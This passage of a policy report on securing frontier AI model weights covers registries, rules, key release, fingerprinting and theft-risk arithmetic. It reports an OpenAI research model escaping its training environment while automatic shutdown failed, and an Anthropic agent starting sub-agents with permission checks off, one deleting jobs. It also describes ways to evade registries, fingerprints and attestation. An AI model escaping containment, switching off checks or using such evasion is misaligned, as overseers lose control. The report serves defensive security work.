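The number of copies is not among the main disputes that RAND describes. The experts may have agreed that fewer copies are better, or they may have had little to argue about because RAND's rules let the developer decide the number.

### The registry in the EU Code of Practice

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out six measures for protecting "unreleased model parameters", meaning weights:

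- The developer keeps a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where it stores them.
- It controls access to those devices, and an alert goes off if somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device.
- It encrypts weights in storage and transit with at least 256-bit security, and keeps the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect secrets.
- It decrypts them only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep data permanently.
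- It uses confidential computing "as appropriate" while the model is running.
- It admits only necessary staff to data centres and regularly inspects the sites for unauthorised people and devices.

The registry and the alerts catch different mistakes. An alert about unmanaged devices would go off if an engineer copied a model to a personal drive, but not if the engineer copied it from one company server to another. The copy on the second server would need an entry in the registry, or the developer would lose track of it.

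The Code describes the registry's purpose as accountability for "all copies of stored model parameters". The word "stored" probably excludes replicas in chip memory, which the Code covers separately under use. A registry could then list one file at a site and omit the 40 replicas loaded from it. But the phrase "all devices and locations" is not limited to the developer's own property, so the registry should also include files in Bedrock accounts or in a customer's building, even if the developer has to rely on Amazon or the customer to report them.

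A developer can keep any number of copies and still comply, as long as it lists them all in a registry and protects them. It may replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same purpose, but it must justify the substitution in its Model Report, which it submits to the European Commission's AI Office before putting a model on the market.

### When are weights "unreleased"?

The Code's glossary does not define the word. If it refers to models not yet on the market, the registry requirement ends on launch day, just as the developer starts copying the model to serving sites around the world. If it refers to weights that nobody outside the developer can download, the requirement continues as long as the model stays closed.

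The second reading fits the text better. In the Code, the adjective describes parameters rather than models, and a developer can sell access to a model without releasing its parameters. Under Samwald and colleagues' text, the security commitments for a model last until the developer makes its weights publicly downloadable or securely deletes them. Those commitments would make little sense if the main protections for weights ended at launch. Under the Code's own terms, readers should also interpret it in light of its aim of reducing risk. The AI Office could settle the question by publishing guidance.

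A separate exemption, which matters more for old models, removes the security commitments for any model less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic's archived copy of Claude 1.0, if there is one, is almost certainly exempt. Checkpoints from early in a training run could be too, before the new model has overtaken the best open one. As open models improve, more closed ones become exempt, and a developer may stop listing copies that it still has.

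This is reasonable for preventing misuse, but less helpful for a developer that wants a complete record. A team that removes a model from its registry when a better open model appears may later struggle to find and delete every copy.

### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

By August 2025, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the registry requirement. Meta refused to sign.

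The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure, whether or not the developer has signed the Code. Samwald and colleagues note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that refuses to sign must show by other means that its security is adequate, and may not have to keep a registry.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. It is less certain how far the Act applies to an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2, because many of the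 Act's duties depend on a model being on the EU market.

The Commission could presumably use these powers to ask for a registry, but the public would not see it. The published summary of a Model Report can leave out anything that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information. Signatories must also report serious incidents involving their models. After a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, they have five days from learning of their model's involvement to send the AI Office a first report.

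A registry of stored files might not have helped OpenAI's staff find the checkpoint they missed for six days in July 2026, because they needed to know where the model was running.

### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project involving people from AI companies, government and the data-centre industry, published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that the project aims to enable US labs to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The draft is not binding. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips, so that labs have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

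Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections, which may cover several sites. The most sensitive models would be kept in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas of the network for systems that need direct access to weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there. Researchers could not type commands directly into an enclave, and experiments designed by AI models would run elsewhere on the network. This would prevent many of the informal working copies that researchers make today, because any program that wrote a copy would first have to pass testing.

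Each enclave has to be in a single facility. A developer may build enclaves at several facilities, each with its own copy of the weights, but may not connect the enclaves directly by network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and any transfer above that limit has to use encrypted physical media. At least two people, one of them with the highest internal clearance, would have to authorise operations on the weights.

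Under the draft, each organisation would set its own limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. The limit would be low enough to make theft impractically slow, given the size of the model and the attackers the organisation expects. This works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

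These rules would prevent much of the training that developers now do across sites. Fireworks AI's average weight update for a trillion-parameter model was 20.3 gibibytes, or about 22 gigabytes. RAND suggests a limit of 50 gigabytes a month for isolated networks, which an enclave would exceed with its third update. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility that sites could train separately and exchange a day's changes on physical media. They leave open whether any long-distance connection could be secure enough to make this unnecessary.

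The draft also barely covers serving the public, since its network contains no publicly accessible systems. It is mainly useful to a lab close to automating AI research, whose best models may be worth more used internally than sold. A developer could follow it for an internal model and still have hundreds of replicas of a weaker public model in commercial clouds.

The draft is also incomplete. It supplements NIST's catalogue of security controls, and later versions are supposed to build on a US defence baseline that incorporates FedRAMP High. A developer that followed the finished standard would then probably have to keep the location records that CM-12 requires.

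### Laws in California, Britain and the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must describe their cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law doesn't prescribe those practices, so a company can comply without promising to count or limit its copies.

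A company that does make such a promise takes on a legal risk. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that developers would face monetary penalties if they broke the commitments in their frameworks. The maximum is $1 million per violation. A developer might therefore prefer to describe its security in general terms rather than commit to a number of copies that an engineer could exceed by accident.

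SB 53 also has weaker rules than the EU Code on reporting thefts. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Under the EU Code, signatories have five days to report a serious breach of this kind, even if nobody has been hurt.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, asks developers and operators to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and to have ways of tracking and securing them. An AI developer's assets include its models. The code also covers secure disposal when an organisation retires a model or transfers it to someone else. It applies to AI systems in general, so an inventory with one line per model could arguably satisfy it, whereas the EU registry must list every device and location.

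In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule made exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it would withdraw it.

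An export rule of this kind restricts the spread of copies between countries, not the number of copies. A developer could have made a thousand copies within the United States without a licence, but it would have needed to know which country each copy was in, including copies that a cloud company made on its behalf. Without the rule, developers have one less reason to track where their copies are.

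### What the companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published policies on the most serious risks from their models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Anthropic has published the most about its controls on weights, but the main provisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026 version) contain no count, cap or inventory of copies. In the policy, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections. Other provisions could affect copies indirectly. A designated executive reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The company also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats. Those logs could reveal an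 unauthorised copy, though Anthropic does not give that as their purpose.

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could greatly help with new biological weapons or automate AI research, but it has not promised to do so alone. Following RAND's benchmark closely would require developers to isolate every copy and move weights out of standard commercial clouds. GovAI points out that the first version of Anthropic's policy was stricter, because the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place.

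In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for its next security standard. They included a comprehensive inventory of the software it uses, compiled by automated scanning, but no equivalent inventory of copies of weights. For access to weights, the plans included temporary rather than permanent access, approval by more than one person, and research tools that work without direct access. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders, and anyone searching for stray copies would have to tell these apart from real ones.

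Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Its plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers how Anthropic protects model weights. SB 53 makes the framework enforceable, so a promise about copies there would bind Anthropic more strongly than one in the voluntary policy.

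OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not known to have promised a count, cap or inventory of copies in their frameworks either. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security controls for models with dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels from RAND's scale. If the company applied RAND's benchmarks for those levels in full, it would have to follow RAND's rules on copying. But Google DeepMind aims only for general alignment with the benchmarks, so it could reach what it considers SL3 without setting the number of copies in advance.

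Two older promises come closer to specifying a number of copies. OpenAI's 2023 policy limited which companies received its unreleased weights, but not how many copies those companies could make. Anthropic's promise to preserve retired models requires keeping at least one copy of each but doesn't cap the number.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google committed to account for their stored copies when they signed the EU Code. None has published evidence of how complete its registry of copies is.

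### Who must record what

| Rule | Whom it applies to | What they have to record | Limit on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL2 | Developers that choose to follow it | Access to weights; regular searches for untracked copies, unless software blocks them | None |
| RAND, SL3 | The same | Each authorised copying of the full weights | A preset number, chosen by the developer |
| RAND, SL5 | The same | As at SL3, with tighter control of data leaving the network | No number; isolated networks or sealed devices only |
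| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, for models at least as capable as the best open ones | All devices and locations that store weights, or an equivalent measure | None |
| SL5 Standard, draft | Nobody yet | Location records likely, through the baseline it will build on | No number; each enclave in one facility |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published description of how they secure unreleased weights | None |
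| UK AI cyber security code | Organisations that choose to follow it | An inventory of assets, including models | None |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Nobody, since its withdrawal | Would have required licences for some exports of weights | None within the United States |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | Security measures, in regular risk reports | None |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks | Each company | No known promise to record copies | None known |

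## How could a developer count and trace every copy?

A developer that signed the EU's Code of Practice has to list every device and location where it stores unreleased weights. If one of those copies leaked, the list wouldn't show who had made it, which file it came from or who could decrypt it. Developers that want a fuller record have to design it themselves. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, finds that widely used security standards don't define weights and checkpoints as critical data and give too little guidance on who may access the systems that save checkpoints.

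### Building the registry

A useful copy registry has one row for each stored copy, not one for each model. Developers don't publish their registries, so these rows are invented. They describe the two-trillion-parameter model used as an example throughout this report.

| No. | Version and form | Location | Operator | Key holder | Purpose | Approver | Expires | Proof of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
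| 1 | Final, 16-bit | Main store, Iowa | Developer | Developer | Master copy | Security chief | Yearly review | – |
| 2 | Final, 16-bit, from no. 1 | Backup store, Ohio | Developer's backup team | Backup team | Recovery | Security chief | Yearly review | – |
| 3 | Final, 8-bit, from no. 1 | Frankfurt | Cloud partner | Cloud partner | Public service, up to 12 replicas | Security chief | 30 June 2027 | – |
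| 4 | Final, 4-bit, from no. 3 | Bank's data centre, Toronto | Cloud partner | Developer | Bank's internal use, up to 2 replicas | Security chief | 31 March 2027 | – |
| 5 | Day 52 checkpoint, full training state | Training cluster | Developer | Developer | Tracing a numerical fault | Head of training | 15 January 2027 | – |
| 6 | Fine-tuned without refusals, 16-bit, from no. 1 | Research server | Developer | Developer | Safety test | Head of testing | 20 November 2026 | Key destroyed 19 November, certificate on file |

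The operator and the key holder need separate columns because they can be different organisations. In row 4, the cloud partner runs the machines in the bank's building but cannot open the file unless the developer releases the key. In row 3, the partner runs the machines and holds the key, so the developer has to rely on the partner to report what happens there.

"From no. 1" records which copy a file was made from. If the master copy turns out to be more dangerous than the developer thought, the developer can use these entries to find every version derived from it, including the 4-bit one in Toronto, which came from the 8-bit file. Row 6 stays in the registry after the deletion because a stolen copy of that version could surface years later, and investigators would need to know who had access to it.

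When a copy has an expiry date, the system deletes it unless somebody asks to keep it, so a forgotten copy doesn't stay in storage. Software has to enforce the date, because a busy researcher can ignore a reminder.

Nobody could keep such a table up to date by hand. A model with 63 daily checkpoints, 20 fine-tuned variants and three number formats stored in each of ten regions needs 113 rows, before counting the files that servers cache on their own disks. The tools that save, convert and transfer weights must therefore add the rows automatically, and the storage system should reject weights without a registry number. For copies that last only seconds, such as those that pass through host memory during a recovery, it makes more sense to register the system that creates them and set a limit than to record each one.

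### Checking the registry against the machines

Even an automatic registry misses copies made with other tools, so the developer has to compare the registry with independent evidence of what its machines hold.

A developer can start with the files it knows about, using a scanner that computes each file's hash and looks it up in the registry. At 2 gigabytes per second, the scanner needs about 33 minutes to read a 4-terabyte file. The developer can also digitally sign the hash with a private key, so that any machine with the matching public key can check that the developer approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which the model's owner encrypts and signs the weights before distributing them. However, an unsigned copy can still run on any machine whose software doesn't reject unsigned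 files.

Hashes are much less useful for finding copies that somebody has changed, because altering a single bit produces a completely different hash.

| What happened to the file | Does its hash still match? | What could still identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed or moved | Yes | The hash |
| Split into different shards | No | Hashes of individual matrices, if the split left them whole |
| Quantised or fine-tuned | No | Numerical comparison with the original |
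| Encrypted under another key | No | Size, location and the record of who wrote it |

The numerical comparison works because rounding changes each weight only slightly. A scanner could calculate the correlation between a million weights from a suspicious file and the weights in the same positions in the original. The correlation would be close to 1 for a 4-bit version of the same model and typically within about 0.001 of zero (1 ÷ √1,000,000) for an unrelated model. An insider could defeat this test by reordering the model's internal units, which moves the weights without changing the model's answers, so a thorough scanner would also have to search for a matching order. Encryption defeats every test of the contents, because well-encrypted weights look like random data.

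Searching by size avoids that problem, but the scanner should add up what each account or folder holds rather than check files one at a time. A 4-bit copy of the example model takes up 1 terabyte, and a researcher might save it as a thousand files of 1 gigabyte each. A search for files above 100 gigabytes would miss all of them. If a tenth of a model's size may be useful to a thief, as RAND assumes, it makes sense to investigate any total above 400 gigabytes that the owner cannot explain. This will produce many false alarms, since training data and video also take up terabytes.

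A developer can also check storage logs for reads that its other records don't explain. Suppose the main store's log shows that machines read 28 terabytes of weights in one day, while the registry and the list of server starts account for six full loads, or 24 terabytes. Someone has to explain the other 4 terabytes, which is the size of one full copy. The cause may be harmless, such as a failed load that restarted or a read by the hash scanner, but it could also be an unrecorded copy.

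Transfers directly between chips, as in some of the reinforcement learning systems described earlier, bypass the store, so its log doesn't record them. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the networks connecting AI chips lack the points where a security team would normally inspect traffic, and that monitoring tools built for office systems may not keep up with the volume.

The developer can cover part of this gap by querying every inference server for the weights it has loaded, then comparing the results with the registry and with the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. A server running a version that the registry lists as deleted needs immediate attention. This check is the most likely to have found the checkpoint that OpenAI's staff overlooked in July 2026, which was still serving requests.

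A developer can estimate how many copies all of these checks missed by planting dummy files. Suppose the security team hides 20 dummies the size of a model around the company's systems without telling the people who run the search. If the search finds 15 of the dummies and 6 real stray copies, its detection rate is 15 ÷ 20 = 75 per cent, and the likely number of real strays is 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8, so about two have not been found. The estimate will be too low if real strays are harder to find than dummies, which seems likely for a copy that somebody hid on purpose.

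### Releasing keys only to approved machines

All of these searches require access to the machines, and a developer can't scan an Amazon account or a bank's server room. Controlling the decryption keys gives it another way to count copies. If the weights are transferred only in encrypted form, each machine must request a key before running the model, and the key server can log every request.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* sets out a current design for this, intended for models that run on somebody else's hardware. It works roughly as follows:

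1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and prepares an approved software package to run them.
2. The operator of the site starts that package in a confidential virtual machine, a section of the server that the hardware isolates from the operator's own software.
3. The processor and the AI chips produce signed measurements of the software and settings they started with. This is the attestation.
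4. A key-release service compares the measurements with the owner's policy.
5. If they match, the service sends the key into the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights there.

The operator can switch the machine off but should never see the key or the readable weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes a separate key-release authority responsible for auditing releases and, by default, gives it no control over the host machines. If the developer runs that authority, the developer can count the working copies in a partner's data centre without relying on the partner's records.

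The number of key releases can exceed the number of running copies, because a replica that crashes and restarts requests the key twice, and a replica that received the key yesterday may have stopped since. A time limit would fix both problems. For example, each release could last an hour, and the approved software could erase the weights from memory if it can't renew the release. If each replica needs its own release, the number of unexpired releases is then the most replicas that can be running. If row 3 of the registry allows 12 replicas, the server can refuse a request for a thirteenth unexpired release. The approved software has to enforce the time limit, because an expired key doesn't erase decrypted weights.

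Commercial products already produce some of the necessary records. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that an outside service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the attestation. Each check produces a token that identifies the environment, the policy applied and the time, according to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. Cohere offers these tokens mainly to reassure customers that nobody can read their prompts, but a developer could keep the same details to record where its weights had run.

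Thiergart and colleagues go further in their draft SL5 standard. They want each AI chip to have its own identity, built in during manufacturing, and to keep proving its state while it runs. They also call for tamper-evident logs, in which each entry typically includes a hash of the previous one, so an administrator who removed an entry would break the chain of hashes. A log tied to individual chips could show which chips had received a key, not just which site had.

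On an air-gapped network, the key server has to be inside the network too. The log then stays with the customer until somebody carries a copy out, so the developer's count could be weeks old.

The count also leaves out any copy that was never encrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a 2025 design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, covers only the period when a model is answering requests and warns that insecure backups could defeat the protection. For models that need SL4 or above, it suggests that the owner may want to keep the weights confidential from the start of training, so that even its own staff can't reach them directly. This would close the gap, because no readable file would ever exist outside approved hardware, but it would require running all of training under confidential computing.

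### What the protection costs

Developers have often cited speed as a reason not to use confidential computing, and Jain and colleagues' estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent slowdown supports them. Newer measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) are more encouraging. They compare the same models on the same server of eight B200 chips with the protection on and off. Training lost 10 to 13 per cent of its throughput with the protection on. Well-configured inference lost only about 1 to 3 per cent, but inference with standard software settings could lose 30 to 40 per cent.

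Most of that difference comes from how often the main processor sends instructions to the chip. With the protection on, each instruction passes through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test that imitated producing one token, with about 181 separate instructions, the time rose from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the engineers recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a single instruction, it took 2,589 microseconds with protection and 2,500 without. Encrypting the traffic between chips adds a delay that recording instructions in advance can't remove, and this delay accounts for the slowdown in training.

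Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which benefits if the technology appears to have low overhead, but they also published the unflattering results and explained what caused them. A more important limit is that they tested only one server. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the example model at 16 bits would need at least 22 chips across three servers, and they did not measure traffic between servers. At 4 bits it would fit on six chips in one server. They also left out attestation and startup time, which matters for a service that often starts new replicas. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues in which swapping one model for another took longer with confidential computing on.

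A developer may accept this cost anyway to protect its customers' privacy. The blogger perfectforward argues in *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* that once the same protected environment holds both prompts and weights, a thief has to break the customers' privacy protection to steal the model.

### How attackers could get round it

NVIDIA's design does not cover several threats, including physical attacks, side channels (stray signals such as timing or power use) and a corrupt administrator of the key-release service. It also does not cover flaws in the inference software, because that software handles readable weights inside the protected area.

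The exclusion of physical attacks leaves a serious gap. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted data passing through, and used it to work out secret keys, including keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can forge an attestation for a machine that has no protection. The researchers showed that the forgery also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing.

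For a developer that counts copies by counting key releases, a forged attestation is worse than an ordinary theft, because the key server would approve the request and log a copy in a protected machine when the key had gone to an attacker who could read everything. The attack requires physical access, so a hacker overseas couldn't carry it out, but a technician in a cloud company's data centre or a customer's own staff could, and they are the people this design is supposed to keep out.

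Jain and colleagues explain that weights are not kept encrypted in the AI chip's own memory, because encrypting it would slow every calculation too much. Asad and Grunseid write that weights do stay encrypted there, but they measured speed and explicitly did not test security, so Jain and colleagues are the better guide on this point.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that even if a chip runs only approved operations, an attacker who controls the host might combine individually harmless ones in an order that sends weights out. They suggest having the chip's own software check the sequence, or merging operations into larger units tested as a whole. They also note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected main processor, so breaking that protection exposes the chip as well.

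A developer that distrusts the hardware could in principle use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says this slows inference by several orders of magnitude. The method would also provide no information about copies whose operators chose not to produce proofs.

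### Fingerprints that differ from copy to copy

A developer can prepare to trace a leaked copy to its source by giving each holder a slightly different version of the model.

A developer could mark each copy by making tiny changes to its weights, in a pattern unique to each holder. Twenty yes-or-no changes are enough to label about a million copies (2²⁰). But rounding the weights to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values for each stored number, which would erase most changes small enough to be harmless. The developer could instead train each version to give unusual answers to a few secret questions. This fingerprint is more likely to survive compression, because rounding usually leaves a model's answers much the same. The developer can also test a suspicious model for it through an ordinary API, without having the model's files.

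Nasery and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had put 24,576 such question-and-answer pairs into Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, without making it less useful. The fingerprints persisted after further training on standard data. This suggests that a developer could give every partner and customer its own set. But in a second 2025 paper, Nasery and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes as a hostile host would, and got past all ten while keeping the models useful. Fingerprints are therefore good evidence against a careless leaker, but a skilled one could probably get around them.

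Thieves with two copies can also compare them and suppress any answer on which the copies disagree. The developer can prepare for this by giving each holder a random half of, say, 60 secret pairs. Any two holders will share about 15 pairs, which the comparison won't reveal. The chance that a particular innocent holder also has all 15 is 0.5¹⁵, or one in 32,768.

A fingerprint can show which copy leaked, but not who leaked it. If hackers took the version in Frankfurt, the fingerprint would point to the cloud partner even if nobody there had helped. All 12 replicas loaded from that file would carry the same fingerprint, so it couldn't show which of them had leaked. If a government stole a model and used it only on its own networks, the developer couldn't ask it the secret questions that reveal the fingerprint.

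Marking each copy also complicates the other checks. Every holder's file has a different hash, so the registry has to record each one, and an update that overwrites the weights carrying the mark may erase part of it. A developer could reasonably fingerprint only the files it sends to outsiders. Mistral had done this with the model that leaked as Miqu. The company traced the leak to a customer, but its chief executive didn't say whether it used the watermark to do so.

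### Halting models from one place

OpenAI has built a different kind of central record, which covers the jobs that use its models. It had a strong reason to do so, because on 20 September 2026 a research model in a restricted training environment found a way to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

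In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping inference jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system connects every research inference workload, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. Monitoring software sends Control Room the ID of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from a model, the inference software checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. At the 20 or so tokens per second that DeepSeek gave each user, an agent could produce about 700 more tokens in that time, enough for several commands.

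If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the inference software refuses all the requests it governs. This makes the list of jobs more trustworthy than one that relies on staff to register their work, because a job that bypasses the system should get no output. Key release gives a registry the same advantage, since an unapproved machine can't decrypt the weights.

According to 凤凰网, the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research workloads and is expanding to other research. The company's public services run on a separate, more centralised system with its own way to take models offline. OpenAI therefore appears to know, at any moment, which research jobs are using its strongest models, and can probably work out which servers are answering those jobs.

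A list of running jobs would show only some of the places where weights are kept. Weights stay loaded on the servers after a job is stopped. The list would also miss backups and old checkpoints that no job is using, and stolen copies running on inference software that doesn't request authorization. To cover stored files, OpenAI would need to link each job number to the number of the copy it uses, then search its registry for copies that no job has used for months.

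## How much would fewer copies reduce the risk of theft, and at what cost?

Once a developer has found all its copies, it can decide which ones to delete. Deleting a copy can cut the risk of theft a lot or hardly at all, depending mainly on which security domain the copy is in.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose each domain that holds the weights has some chance, *p*, of losing them to a thief in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The weights stay safe only if every domain protects them, so the chance of at least one theft is:

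1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Take a developer that keeps its weights in one domain with a 1 per cent chance of theft per year. It then expands to five by adding two equally good domains, a cloud partner at 2 per cent and a weaker partner at 5 per cent. The chance of at least one theft becomes:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 9.7 per cent

At these rates, the chance of a theft over five years would be about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the original domain alone. The percentages are invented, because nobody has published data that would support real ones, but they illustrate how unevenly the risk can be spread. Dropping the weaker partner would cut the yearly chance of a theft to 4.9 per cent, while dropping all three of the 1 per cent domains would cut it only to 6.9 per cent.

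The formula counts domains rather than replicas because a thief who takes over a domain's administrator accounts can probably reach everything in it and needs only one copy. A thousand more replicas barely change that part of the risk. Each replica does add a small risk of its own, for example that a technician steals a server with the weights cached on its disk. If the added risk is one in ten million per replica per year, a thousand replicas raise a domain's total from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent. At one in 100,000, they would raise it to almost 2 per cent. Extra replicas therefore add little risk only if the operator protects each server well, for instance by not leaving readable weight files on local disks.

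### Linked risks and selective thieves

The risks of theft at different sites are unlikely to be independent. Several sites may run the same serving software or rely on the same confidential computing chips, so one flaw could expose them all. If each site's own risk stays the same, at least one theft is less likely than it would be with independent risks, because the break-ins tend to happen together. Five thefts through one flaw are also hardly worse than one, since a single copy gives the thief the model.

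In the extreme case, any flaw that opened a well-protected domain would also open all the weaker ones. The combined risk would then be 5 per cent, the same as the weakest domain's. It would also be 5 per cent if there were only one group of thieves and it attacked only the weakest domain.

| Assumption | All five domains | Without the 5% partner | Without the three 1% domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 9.7% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
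| Fully linked risks, or thieves who attack only the weakest domain | 5% | 2% | 5% |

Dropping the weakest domain cuts the risk by about half or more in both rows, but dropping the strong ones helps only if the risks are at least partly independent. The improvement could be smaller in practice, because thieves who lose their easiest target may put more effort into the next one. Anthropic's security roadmap similarly describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link".

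Shared administrators are harder to fit into the formula. If the same people can log in to two sites with the same accounts, the sites are one domain, and counting them as two overstates the risk. But an attack can also spread from one site to another through a shared system. The software that sends weights to all five domains has to read the master copy, and it may have login details for every site. If that software also handles unreleased models, thieves who break in at a partner that has only last year's model could reach this year's.

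Using different suppliers can reduce the danger from shared flaws. For links between facilities, Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryption devices in a row, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. Doing the same with AI chips would be expensive, because the serving software would have to work on both kinds of chip.

### The December 2026 security assessments

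The risk of theft by the strongest attackers may be far higher than 1 per cent. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) gives the same rating. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither fully meets SL3.

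Anthropic disputed this description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Anthropic's objection has some merit, because RAND's SL3 benchmark covers matters that outsiders cannot easily check, such as how many people can copy the weights. But the objection mainly affects whether Anthropic is slightly above or slightly below SL3. Even full SL3 is not meant to stop sophisticated state attackers, whom Anthropic's August risk report put out of scope. The accounts of the assessments also give each company a single rating, so they do not show whether its own systems or a partner's are the weak point.

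If a determined state had a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from any one domain, it would have a 97 per cent chance of getting them from at least one of five (1 − 0.5⁵). Closing four of the domains would still leave it with a 50 per cent chance. Reducing the number of domains therefore does little against such an attacker unless the developer also makes the remaining one much more secure.

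### What a developer gives up

Keeping fewer copies makes a service less reliable. A site that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. With two independent sites, each able to handle all the traffic, both would be down together for only about half a minute a year (0.001 × 0.001 of the time). But the developer would have to pay for twice the chips it needs at its busiest moment. To survive the loss of one of *n* equal sites, it needs this much capacity:

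peak demand × n ÷ (n − 1)

Running a service from fewer sites takes more chips for the same reliability. To cover the loss of one site, a service with five sites needs 25 per cent extra capacity, while one with 20 needs about 5 per cent. Thiergart and colleagues list availability as a security objective alongside secrecy, because an enemy state may want to stop a rival from using its own model.

Disaster recovery requires only two or three archives, as long as they are not all under the same administrators. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs, apparently by mistake. A similar mistake in a storage system could delete a developer's only copy of a model.

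Users far from the nearest site would usually wait only about a tenth of a second longer per request. Promises about where processing happens are more restrictive, because a developer that closes its only site in a jurisdiction can no longer offer local processing there. A promise that covers a larger area, such as the EU, is easier to keep.

The effect on research is harder to estimate. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that better security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anthropic built prototypes of isolated environments to measure the effect on research, but its roadmap gives no result. In May 2026 it had postponed the deadline for this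 work from 15 May to 30 September to focus on a long list of ordinary security improvements, which it expected to bring greater safety benefits in the meantime. Its decision suggests that a developer may have more urgent security work than isolating its weights.

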